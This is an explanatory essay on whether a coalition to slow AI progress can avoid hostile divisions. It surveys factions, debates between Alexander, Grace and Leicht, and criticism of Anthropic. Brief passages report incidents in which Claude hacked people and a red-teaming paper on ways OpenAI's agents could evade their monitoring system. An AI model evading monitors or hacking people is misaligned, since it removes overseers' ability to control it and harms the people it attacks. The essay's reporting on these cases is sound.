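# Can a political coalition against AI progress avoid damaging battle lines? The dispute over tactics

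## What the dispute is about

A coalition against AI progress is an alliance of groups with different worries about artificial intelligence (AI) that jointly push for slower or more restricted development. In late 2026 the United States has most of the groups needed to form one. Some researchers fear that AI systems will escape human control. Other critics object to biased software and surveillance, teachers' unions give money to campaigns against the industry, religious conservatives worry about children and families, and residents of small towns fight data centres planned near them. These people agree on little else, and many of them vote for different parties. People who want to slow AI disagree about whether joining forces would win support that none of these groups could win alone or create enemies they could have avoided. Nearly all the relevant campaigns and polls are American, so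 what holds there may not hold elsewhere.

### Why slow AI, and how

AI safety advocates are chiefly concerned with catastrophic risks from advanced AI, including loss of human control. They argue for delay because companies are improving their systems quickly, and nobody yet has a dependable way to make a system far more capable than people (a "superintelligence") pursue the aims its makers intended. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) list human extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse by malicious actors as possible results of building such a system too early. If safety research needs more time than competition between companies allows, advocates argue, delay is worthwhile even before anyone knows exactly how to use the extra time.

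Slowing AI can mean several things. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, includes both measures intended to slow AI and measures that require safety before a particular development goes ahead. A voluntary pause needs no law. In March 2023, an open letter asked every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Regulation makes slowing compulsory within one country, and a treaty would extend the requirement to others. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would cap the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research but let people keep the AI applications they already have. Much of the proposal concerns verification because the two governments do not trust each other.

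Local limits on data centres are much narrower in scope. New York became the first state to impose a moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year pause in 2026, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). Such a pause doesn't stop a company from training models in another state. Many of its supporters care more about electricity bills than about superintelligence, so their reasons for wanting a slower industry overlap little with those of AI safety advocates.

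### Three battle lines

A battle line is a lasting division into hostile camps. Campaigners against AI progress risk creating one between advocates and AI developers, between the political parties, or among their own allies, and trying to avoid one of these divisions can create another.

An AI safety advocate who stays on good terms with a developer can come into conflict with other advocates. This has happened with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Seven senior employees left OpenAI to found the company in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously enough. Some advocates now regard Anthropic as the cautious developer that can set standards for its rivals and warn governments from inside the industry. Others call it hypocritical for building what it warns about. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* describes "open wounds and persistent online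 attacks" between the two camps.

Polarisation between parties takes two forms. Issue polarisation is a widening gap between what the parties' supporters think about a policy. Affective polarisation is dislike of the other party's supporters, whatever the policy, so voters can agree about AI and still detest each other. Many people have no settled view of a new subject and take one from a party cue, a signal of where their party or its leader stands. When Hochul signed the New York order, a White House official gave Republican voters a plain cue by telling Axios that "Democrats want to stifle innovation". Whether such cues decide elections depends on salience, meaning how much an issue matters to voters regardless of which side they take, because someone who wants AI regulated may still vote on the price of petrol.

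Humans First describes itself as a conservative group that campaigns against data centres. Having such a group involved makes it harder to dismiss the cause as a Democratic one. Its chair, Amy Kremer, is a veteran of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. After people with anti-Trump signs turned up at protests Humans First organised in July 2026, conservative outlets disavowed the group, and critics accused it of being a front for the left. It had been recruiting on the left, and in spring 2026 Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quoted Alex McCoy, its "Head of Left Coalition". Its attempt to work across party lines created a new conflict among conservatives.

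Allies on the left also disagree about AI risk. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) contrasts Senator Bernie Sanders, who warns of grave risks to humanity, with the many on the left who dismiss such warnings as "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates AI's power and so helps the companies selling it. Both sides distrust those companies and could unite in a campaign against them, but they would lose the developers' goodwill. In *I was Zohran’s campaign manager*, themayadecline (2026) warns AI safety advocates not to count on either OpenAI or Anthropic once substantial checks on their power are under discussion. themayadecline managed Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York and is a senior adviser to Guardrails Alliance, a group that campaigns against candidates with AI-industry backing.

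### The factions

Two guides map the groups involved, each using its writer's own labels. Kate Gage, executive director of the Higher Ground Institute, names six factions: AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists, the Tech Right and Pragmatists. Gage updated the map in *The AI factions* (2026) on 6 November, three days after the midterm elections to Congress. Michel Justen's guide, which began as a talk for new AI journalists, covers four similar groups. Justen works at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and discloses that its funders include Coefficient Giving, a major backer of AI safety work.

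The AI safety faction grew out of online forums and the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good they can by reasoning from evidence. Justen traces much of it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who began writing about how to build a benevolent AI around 2001 and now wants development stopped. After ChatGPT appeared, prominent computer scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined the cause, and its concerns widened to include job loss and concentrated power. The faction now also has super PACs, American political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. According to Gage, Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit at the centre of the Public First network, which backs Democrats through one super PAC and Republicans through another.

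AI ethics advocates focus mainly on present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. Their field took shape in the mid-2010s around research on biased software, and its leading figures include Timnit Gebru, formerly of Google. Gage credits them with influence but found no campaign spending. Their relations with the AI safety faction are poor. In *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, Chen urges people who care about AI's real-world harms to resist the "AI safety" label, arguing that it risks producing a bureaucracy of technical audits in which no one questions why companies gather so much data. In Europe, the group AlgorithmWatch says in its *Position Paper* that it takes long-term risks seriously but objects that the schools of thought most focused on them receive a disproportionate share of resources.

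AI populists see AI mainly as a question of who holds power and wealth, and they name the AI companies as their opponent. Gage's *The AI Factions* (Higher Ground guide, September edition) distinguishes them from all the other factions, which start from a view of what AI is. Their main tactic is to push for data centre moratoriums, because they expect a slower buildout to widen the range of policies that politicians will consider, though some of them think this is the wrong fight. Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors fund their super PACs, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together. Gage describes their aim as making AI-industry money toxic and making the Democrats the party that stands up to it.

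MAGA populists, named after Donald Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again", share the distrust of big technology companies and also fear for jobs, children, family and religion. Their best-known voice is Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. They have no super PAC on this issue. Their opponents within the Republican Party are the Tech Right, investors and executives who expect AI to bring abundance and believe that regulation protects incumbents and helps China. They want federal pre-emption, a national law that would stop states from making their own AI rules. The Tech Right's Leading the Future network received $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman.

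Most elected Republicans belong to neither camp. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes a large middle group that is friendly to business, holds no strong views on AI and is open to persuasion. The remaining group, Gage's Pragmatists, works on the text of bills and stays out of campaigns.

Any map of these factions is inexact. Gage counts Alliance for a Better Future among the Tech Right's allies, while The American Conservative presents it as a socially conservative group and quotes one of its advisers comparing unconstrained AI development to a runaway train. The factions also use the same words differently. Gage says "safety" means extinction risk to one faction, bias to another and child protection to a third, while the Tech Right sees it as a disguised attempt by large companies to write their own rules. The factions also do not fight hardest where they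 differ most. The policy commentator Anton Leicht points out in *The Devil You Know* that the Tech Right singles out AI safety advocates for attack, although they are perhaps the most pro-technology and least left-wing of its critics.

### From ChatGPT to the midterms

- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI safety advocates were already arguing over whether to turn against the companies.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the letter asking for a six-month pause. Elon Musk signed it. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not, as Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted.
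- May 2023: The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did sign a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
- June 2024: After a senior safety researcher's noisy departure from OpenAI, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) reported that a goal the whole industry once shared had become an ideological fight.
- July 2025: The Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Sanders and Senator Elizabeth Warren had opposed the moratorium, and so had Bannon.
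- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers.
- October 2025: The Future of Life Institute launched a call to prohibit superintelligence. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, names Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, among the first signatories.
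- December 2025: A second attempt at pre-emption had failed in Congress, and Trump signed an executive order to sue states over their AI laws and withhold funds from them. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach*, argue that the order clarified where each political camp stood.
- April 2026: An attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted in an online forum of PauseAI, an activist group. PauseAI condemned the attack.
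- June 2026: Guardrails Alliance launched to counter what Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, put at more than $100 million of Silicon Valley money behind pro-AI candidates.
- October 2026: Guardrails Alliance began a campaign against industry-backed candidates of both parties, which Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, was first to report.
- November 2026: Leading the Future lost every competitive general-election race it entered, in a year when Democrats gained seats across the country.

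### Four positions

By December 2026, people who wanted AI slowed held roughly four positions on tactics. Some AI safety advocates want to stay on good terms with AI developers and work with them on safety. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, would rely on experts and narrow organisations that each represent one constituency, rather than on a mass movement. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Keep the Coalition Large*, want the widest possible coalition behind a ban on superintelligence, with members free to disagree about everything else. McCoy and the adviser to Guardrails Alliance would join the populist fight against AI companies and campaign on jobs, surveillance and children's safety together with the risk of extinction.

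## The case for staying on good terms with AI developers

In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared, the blogger Scott Alexander published "Why Not Slow AI Progress?" on his site, Astral Codex Ten. The essay explained why AI safety advocates were not fighting the AI companies, and why he thought their reasons were good. It is still a useful statement of the case for friendly relations because it depends on claims about particular companies, which we can now compare with four years of events.

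### Alexander's argument

Alexander asks readers to imagine that Exxon and Greenpeace belonged to a single "fossil fuel community" whose members went to the same parties and moved freely between drilling and protest. The AI field was much like that in 2022. Two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies trying to make AI more capable. People worried about AI had also helped start the leading companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, and OpenAI's founders spoke openly of the dangers. Anthropic had just raised $580 million, mostly from effective altruists and from rationalists, an overlapping community with a long-standing interest in AI risk.

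Alexander worried mainly about a race. If many companies compete to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can), none of them has much time for safety, so he preferred a careful team with a clear lead. He thought a shaming campaign modeled on climate activism would most harm the companies most capable of feeling shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their leaders gave in or their staff quit, the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook and Salesforce, which he thought cared less about safety.

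Alexander illustrated the choice with invented dates, asking whether readers would rather OpenAI built superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook built it in 2044. Heavy regulation could slow all the American companies together, but then China might build it in 2048. He admitted that other dates might change the answer. If the choice were between 2030 and 2060, safety research might advance so far in the extra thirty years that even sceptics would use it.

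Advocates would also lose the cooperation they already had if they fought the companies. The companies paid for safety teams, gave them the latest models and listened to proposals for voluntary restraint, such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results. Outside the companies, the safety field recruits from students and academics who mostly like AI research. Alexander feared that if advocates tried to stop that research, researchers would come to see them the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. He called the argument for turning on the companies "pretty slim".

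Alexander did not rule out slowing AI by other means. He expected more people to want action as AI's effects grew stranger, and suggested that safety advocates might then join a coalition with proponents of algorithmic fairness, anti-tech conservatives, organised labour and civil libertarians opposed to surveillance. He also considered a law that most of those allies would hate, which would let only three big companies research AGI and require them to do it slowly. This would protect the companies from competitors while giving safety advocates the delay they wanted. As a "sort-of-libertarian", he disliked the idea but was willing to accept it.

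In AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, Jeffrey Heninger offers another reason why AI safety researchers and company researchers are so close. He argues that both hope for a technological utopia and see AGI as the best tool for building it. They disagree mainly about how hard it will be to make AGI safe. Most environmentalists have no such bond with oil companies, because they want either less energy use or energy from other sources. Heninger compares AI safety researchers to the minority who accept fossil fuels and work on cleaner coal and safer pipelines. He would like to see more people who want space travel and cures for disease but refuse to treat AGI as the inevitable route to them. If he is right, good relations with developers partly reflect a shared goal, and allies who never held that goal have less reason to value those relations.

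### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who also writes for AI Impacts, answered Alexander in December 2022. She was unsure whether any particular attempt to slow AI was wise, but thought advocates had dismissed the idea for weak reasons. She argued that they were willing to take on the enormous technical problem of making a superintelligence safe, but gave up on political problems that might be no harder.

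Alexander's choice between OpenAI and Facebook assumes a race that somebody must win. Grace tests that assumption with simple games. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs one unit and the better-armed side takes the other's ten units, so each side should build whatever the other does. Now suppose that building AI brings a 50% chance of destroying everything, which costs each side ten units. If the world survives, a side that built alone takes the other's ten. One side can then expect these results:

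| | The other side builds | The other side does not build |
|---|---|---|
| This side builds | −6 | −1 |
| This side does not build | −10 | 0 |

Each side now does best by copying the other, so if neither builds, neither has a reason to start. With the same payoffs, building is always the better choice when the chance of destruction is below 45%, and always the worse one when it is above 90%. Grace acknowledges that the numbers are made up, but the example still shows that having a rival is not enough to justify racing, because the better choice depends on how dangerous the technology is.

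In a second model, each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half the value of one side's safety work reaches the other. In one example, the rival spends everything on speed, and unsafe AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Even then, the best response in the model is to spend everything on safety and let the rival win, since the winner will then be halfway to a safe design. Grace calls these models flawed but thinks they are better than the intuition that favours racing. A careful winner is also of little use if nobody has found a way to make the system safe.

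On the problem of coordination with China, Grace argues that countries often hold back from the same technology without a treaty. Few countries pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of people, and when a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, the authorities there imprisoned him. Grace also argues that if the United States would slow down were it not for China, then China is well placed to propose that both slow down.

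Grace also objects to describing a push for slower AI as "defecting" against friends in the companies. Many AI researchers share the worry. In surveys, the median machine learning researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%. Researchers also have no moral right to endanger everyone else. Companies might well retaliate, but Grace would call that a risk of punishment, not a betrayal by the advocates. This answers the moral objection but not the practical one, which is that retaliation could cost safety teams their budgets. Grace's essay does not estimate how likely that is.

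She answers the practical objection by asking who "we" are. If safety advocates would lose valuable friends by opposing the companies, people without such friends could oppose them instead. Unions, parents and foreign governments have a stake in the outcome and no model access to lose. This may be the essay's most useful point for a coalition, since it allows some members to cooperate with the companies while others campaign against them. That arrangement works only if the companies can tell the two groups apart or don't mind the campaigning.

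Grace thought even a short delay could be worthwhile. One extra year gives the world eight billion person-years, only a tiny fraction of which need go into safety, and public opinion or relations between governments may improve in the meantime. Clumsy regulation might be enough to cause a delay, because obstructing a technology takes far less understanding than improving it. Grace doubted that the good intentions of safety-minded people inside the companies would matter much if they switched on a dangerous system anyway, but would still "pay a lot to be in the room to try".

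### Is a careful group still in the lead?

The three companies that Alexander wanted to protect still make the strongest AI models. People now dispute whether these companies are careful, especially Anthropic, which has done the most to present itself as careful. Alexander wrote in 2022 that it was probably only a matter of time before Anthropic started building the kind of thing it had warned about.

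In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned over the risk of human extinction. The company's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alexander wanted careful people to lead AI development because they would use whatever safety methods existed at the time. Hubinger's admission weakens that argument more than an outside complaint would, because he was in a good position to know what methods existed.

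Anthropic responded to Coxon by saying it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards, City AM reported in *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It cited its tests for dangerous abilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when to slow development or add protections. In February, however, the company had removed the policy's promises to pause regardless of what its competitors did.

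Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a fuller defence in October, after the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine of the company's actions that seemed to contradict its warnings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the exchange. Calvin's list included computing deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the weakened pause commitments. Amodei treated the spending as ordinary business and defended the weaker commitments as necessary flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled other items better, including a letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude had hacked people. He countered with costly choices the company had made, such as delaying a model called Mythos, supporting California's AI safety law SB 53 and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

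The list rests on a theory that Amodei calls the "race to the top". It holds that a company that builds AI responsibly at the frontier raises the standard for its competitors, and that it has far more influence there than it would from further back. Alexander also prefers careful leaders, but Amodei is himself one of the leaders. The theory also gives such a company a reason to match every advance its rivals make. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, thinks Anthropic may be the best company available and still fall well short of what the situation needs.

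AI ethics advocates never thought there was a careful group of AI developers. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic has always focused too much on future catastrophe and too little on the errors and misuse of present chatbots. Alexander's argument carries little weight with people who share her view.

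### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics tried the sort of shaming Alexander had warned against. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers allege that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", uses its safety image to attract investors and staff, and has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that serve its own interests. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

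*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CAIS also accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. The charge about lobbying followed the leak of a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, explains that the draft turned months-old public proposals into legal language and left out newer ideas, including Amodei's on pacing AI development. Mowshowitz objects that the draft would have overridden so much state law that passing nothing might have been better.

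More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include Nate Soares of MIRI, the leaders of PauseAI, the AI ethicist Rumman Chowdhury, and Tim Estes, chairman of the socially conservative Alliance for a Better Future. Bill McKibben and Phil Aroneanu, two founders of the climate campaign 350.org, also signed, making them real examples of the environmentalists Alexander imagined. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed too. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, said that the signers "disagree on almost everything".

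The statement is a poor model for the coalition Alexander imagined, though that range makes it look like one. Its signers asked for no law or delay, and an accelerationist could hardly have signed if they had. Several signers run AI businesses. People who want AI slowed and people who want Anthropic's competitors to do better can both sign it.

It does support Alexander's prediction about which developers would be shamed. The introduction says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but that the signers chose Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". A developer that had never made promises about safety would not have been targeted. Soares, posting as So8res (2026), answers in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that the promises create the obligation. He is unsure whether it can be right to build a deadly technology on the grounds that others would do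 it less safely. But he is sure that anyone who tries must do everything possible to change the circumstances that force the choice, and he thinks Anthropic's leaders have not done so.

Ten days after the statement, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described an open break between Anthropic and parts of the safety community. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson repeated the race-to-the-top argument and said the company remained true to its vision, but did not answer the statement's charges one by one.

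Alexander also predicted that shame would slow the more careful developers and let less careful ones take the lead. Nothing so far supports this. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its share offering, the largest on record. Its market value has since fallen from about $1.76 trillion to closer to $1 trillion, but AI shares in general fell that autumn. A statement from one month is also a weak test, because Alexander had in mind a long campaign that made talented people ashamed to work for these companies. Coxon's resignation is closer to that than signatures are.

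### Does friendliness still buy access?

Some outsiders now have better access than anyone described in 2022. In October, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, access much like an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements allow these organisations to publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

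These arrangements depend on the companies' consent, and it is hard to imagine either company offering a desk to an organisation that wanted to shut the company down. But goodwill may not be the only reason for the offers. Both companies had signed voluntary commitments at the White House in September, and Reuters reported on 3 December that they had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Public alarm had also grown. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the heads of leading AI companies themselves called for a slowdown after Coxon resigned. A company under that much pressure has reason to let inspectors in whether or not it likes them.

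METR has continued to work with OpenAI after publishing unwelcome findings about the company. On 22 October, its paper *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) described several ways OpenAI's AI agents could avoid the system meant to watch them. METR also found that OpenAI was not monitoring some training runs when the tests began. OpenAI extended its monitoring, and a few weeks later it named METR as one of its embedded assessors. Amodei told Calvin that "strong antibodies against corporate power are a healthy feature of a free society".

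But finding faults as an invited expert is very different from campaigning to stop the company's work, and few people do both. None of the signers named on the statement's website lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or Goodfire as an affiliation. That could reflect the division of labour that Grace's question about "we" suggests, with evaluators inside and campaigners outside. It could also mean that organisations with access keep quiet to protect it, in which case friendliness has a drawback that Alexander left out.

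Companies have been able to pay individuals to stay silent. A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, relays an allegation that Anthropic put hidden non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and dropped them only after the public criticised OpenAI for doing the same. If this is true, open criticism of one company made it easier for safety staff at another to speak.

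There is less evidence about goodwill among AI researchers in general. The statement's signers include Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for work on AI, and Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American scientific society, so at least some prominent researchers do not take an attack on one company as an attack on their field. They might feel differently about a campaign to halt AI research, which Alexander feared would turn them into Texas oilmen.

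### Evidence that would decide it

Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI and Google would be a rough natural experiment, because all three faced the same market and government but critics singled out Anthropic. If hostility reduces safety work, the share of staff and computing power that Anthropic gives to safety should fall relative to the other two after November 2026. Checking this would require the companies to publish comparable figures. A fall would still be ambiguous, because Anthropic acquired public shareholders the day after the statement appeared, and they could push for the same cut for other reasons.

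Developers' decisions about access would provide a cleaner test. If Anthropic or OpenAI ended its arrangements with organisations whose staff had joined a public campaign, but kept them with similar organisations whose staff had not, Alexander's fear would look well founded. It would look exaggerated if METR employees could sign the next such statement and keep their desks. Testimony from departing safety researchers would also help. They have said a good deal about why they left, and they could also say whether outside attacks had reduced their teams' funding or influence, or had strengthened their position in internal arguments.

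Surveys of machine learning researchers, like Grace's, could measure the effect on recruitment by asking respondents whether they would take a job in safety and what they think of the people campaigning to slow AI, then repeating the questions after a major campaign. A drop in willingness to work on safety among those who had heard of the campaign would support Alexander's view. If Anthropic restored its promise to pause on its own, and staff or directors cited the criticism as the reason, shame would have made a company more careful without first making it lose its lead.

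## The case against building a mass movement

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, fears that a popular campaign would hurt its own cause, whereas Alexander worried that a hostile one would hurt the more careful AI companies. Leicht published "Don't Build An AI Safety Movement" in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, on 3 September 2025, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book. PauseAI was growing, and MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, had begun steering recruits towards movement-building. Some advocates believed the public already cared about AI risk and needed a way to show it. Others wanted to teach the public to care, or had lost faith in quiet persuasion after few successes in Washington.

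Leicht expected such a movement to recruit through worries people already had about jobs, the environment, inequality and technology companies. Arguments about losing control of AI had made magazine covers but had never become a political platform. He thought a movement built this way would be hard to steer, and that its failures would make AI safety advocates lose the genuine public support and the reputation for expertise they already had.

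### Fixed demands

According to Leicht, people join a movement for loose ideas and specific demands, and judge it by whether it wins those demands. He thinks this approach is a bad fit for AI policy because nobody yet knows which rules will be useful in a few years. That depends, for example, on how good Chinese models become and on whether AI improves mainly through bigger training runs or through more computing power when a model answers a question.

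One of Leicht's examples is a pause at the level of GPT-4, roughly what the open letter of 2023 asked for. A movement built on that demand would now be asking for a limit that every leading developer passed long ago. Another is a legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cover any model whose training took more than that many floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). But a developer can also make a model more capable by letting it work longer on each answer, which adds nothing to the training total. He thought both demands were already unworkable in 2025.

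Leicht's example of what movements do well is Britain's campaign to leave the European Union, which united people who disliked the EU for very different reasons behind a single demand. Their support didn't transfer to other causes, and UKIP, the party most identified with leaving, did poorly in the years after the referendum. AI safety advocates had no demand on that scale when Leicht wrote. They were asking for transparency rules and whistleblower protections, which rarely draw large protests.

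One reader, commenting on the essay, drew a different lesson from Brexit, arguing that changing its demands had not weakened the coalition behind it. Less than a decade after the referendum, much the same coalition had reassembled under the same leader, who now said that elites had thwarted Brexit. The reader added that ever-growing demands seldom produce good policy. So this is evidence against Leicht's doubt that a movement can survive a change of demands, but it doesn't resolve his doubt about the laws the movement would win.

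The following month, the Future of Life Institute made the larger demand, a prohibition on superintelligence. A ban on an outcome doesn't go out of date when training methods change, but the technical limits in the law that enforces it can. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, officials would have to revise the cap on training runs as methods improved. They could do this without asking the public to campaign for a new cap, so Leicht's argument is much weaker against a movement that leaves technical limits to a regulator.

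He also argues that supporters could not see whether they were winning. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and show that they are still pursuing the same goal. Campaigners against AI progress cannot see a fall in the risk of extinction, so they have no such measure to justify a change of demand, and the change can feel like betrayal. Some apparent victories could also be setbacks. If a company stops releasing its strongest models but keeps using them internally, outsiders know less about them, and someone could still steal them.

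Campaigners against nuclear weapons had a similar problem, since nobody can observe the probability of a nuclear war, but they could count warheads. Campaigners against AI could count advanced chips or large training runs, though these are cruder measures because a small run may become more dangerous as methods improve. Experts cannot see the risk fall either, but a few dozen of them can explain a change of course to one another more easily than to a crowd.

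### Capture by other causes

Movement capture happens when a movement comes to serve aims other than those it was built for. Leicht thought a safety movement would be especially easy to capture, because anger at corporations and fear for jobs are simpler to campaign on than the risk of losing control of AI. Politicians would have little reason to resist this, since a legislator who hears only that people want AI regulated can satisfy them with a law that does almost nothing about catastrophic risk.

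In March 2026 Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data centre construction. Leicht argued in *Press Play To Continue* that such a bill could pass only with the support of an "anti-AI omnicause" of people worried about work, wealth, the environment and extinction. Most of these groups have larger lobbies than AI safety advocates. He predicted that once bargaining started, the safety advocates would lose the details that mattered to them. They might get a pause without a ban on exporting chips, or limits on released products without limits on research inside the companies.

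He considers a partial pause worse than no pause. If only the United States stopped, the chips, money and researchers would move to countries where American voters have no say. Preventing that would require an international treaty, which could take years to negotiate, but politicians preparing for the 2028 presidential primaries would want a victory much sooner.

Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* agreed that traditional safety concerns were "a very junior partner" in the coalition. It noted that the bill never defined "safe" or "effective" and did not discuss how to reach a treaty. But a reply in the discussion of *contra leicht on ai pauses*, a rebuttal from spring 2026, pointed out that the bill included a ban on exporting advanced AI chips to countries without laws against existential risk. This is one of the provisions Leicht expected allies to trade away. However, the bill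 had almost no chance of becoming law, so its sponsors had not yet had to trade anything.

The rebuttal also objects that Leicht's fear requires an odd balance of power, in which safety advocates are strong enough to make a pause popular but too weak to influence its terms. It argues that an anti-AI movement was forming anyway and that safety advocates would do better to join and steer it. Leicht replied that he also expected the movement to happen. He worried that advocates of the extinction argument could damage its standing by attaching it to a movement they couldn't redirect. That is plausible, because a small group needs far less power to harm its own reputation than to change a large coalition's demands.

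"Capture" may also be the wrong word. *AI populism's warning shots*, from April 2026, predicts that most people who protest against AI or regulate it will care mainly about how it affects their existing beliefs and political agendas. Such people did not take over a safety movement, since most never belonged to one. themayadecline is less worried about their influence than Leicht is. On this view, laws against denying people health benefits or putting chatbots in schools also cut AI companies' profits and make society better able to withstand a catastrophe. But a law about school chatbots wouldn't stop a company from training a dangerous model.

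### Allies who use one word for different things

Some advocates call this worry "conflationary alliances", a phrase from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. His *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023) describes informal interviews with about thirty people, mostly academics, on what they meant by "consciousness". They gave 17 different answers, including introspection, being awake, and feeling pleasure and pain. Most were surprised to learn what the others had said. Nearly all considered consciousness valuable, but they were valuing different things.

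Critch argues that an alliance of this kind grows because of the confusion, and that its members resist a precise definition, deliberately or out of habit, because it would break the alliance into smaller groups. His evidence is thin, since he took few notes and reported the answers from memory. Reviewers on the forum where the post appeared objected that his method could not support his conclusion, though one of them still thought the concept valuable. Critch suggested that "safety" and "alignment" (making AI pursue the aims its makers intend) might be other cases, but chose not to argue the point.

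The factions' conflicting uses of "safety", which Gage noted, fit his description. "Pause" could cause more trouble, because it is a demand. In ChinaTalk's *how ai becomes a political crisis*, an interview recorded a few months before the midterms, Leicht said that people worried about jobs mainly want to keep AI out of workplaces. They may not mind if companies keep building stronger models for internal use, which is what people worried about extinction most want to prevent.

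Safety advocates disagree about how much this matters. In one online discussion, a participant said that most people they had spoken to in the field wanted to use other concerns about AI as a "force multiplier" for shared policy goals. Another replied that the policies likely to help were drastic, such as banning private individuals from owning more than eight of the processors used to train AI, or negotiating an international pause with China. This second participant argued that politicians would accept such policies only if they understood the danger accurately, so talk of unrelated harms was a distraction. They would have felt differently if a useful and politically realistic policy lacked only votes.

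A broad alliance can avoid confusion if its members agree on what a ban means, even if they openly give different reasons for wanting one. They could test their agreement by writing down which activities the ban would stop and what would have to happen before it ended.

### The charge of astroturfing

Astroturfing means making a paid campaign look like a grassroots one. Leicht thinks even the suspicion of it would be harmful. A politician who meets 5,000 people protesting against AI cares less about their votes than about the many others who may feel the same. If donors recruited the protesters, their turnout is no longer evidence that many others agree, and the politician may start to doubt protesters whom nobody recruited.

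He points to the Senate's 2025 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws, which he credits to senators' belief that the opposition was genuine. In a footnote, he says the opposition avoided the charge of astroturfing only because PauseAI contributed a tiny amount compared with Bannon's supporters. He wrote that Trump administration officials were already tracking money from AI safety donors and dismissing much of the advice they could link to it.

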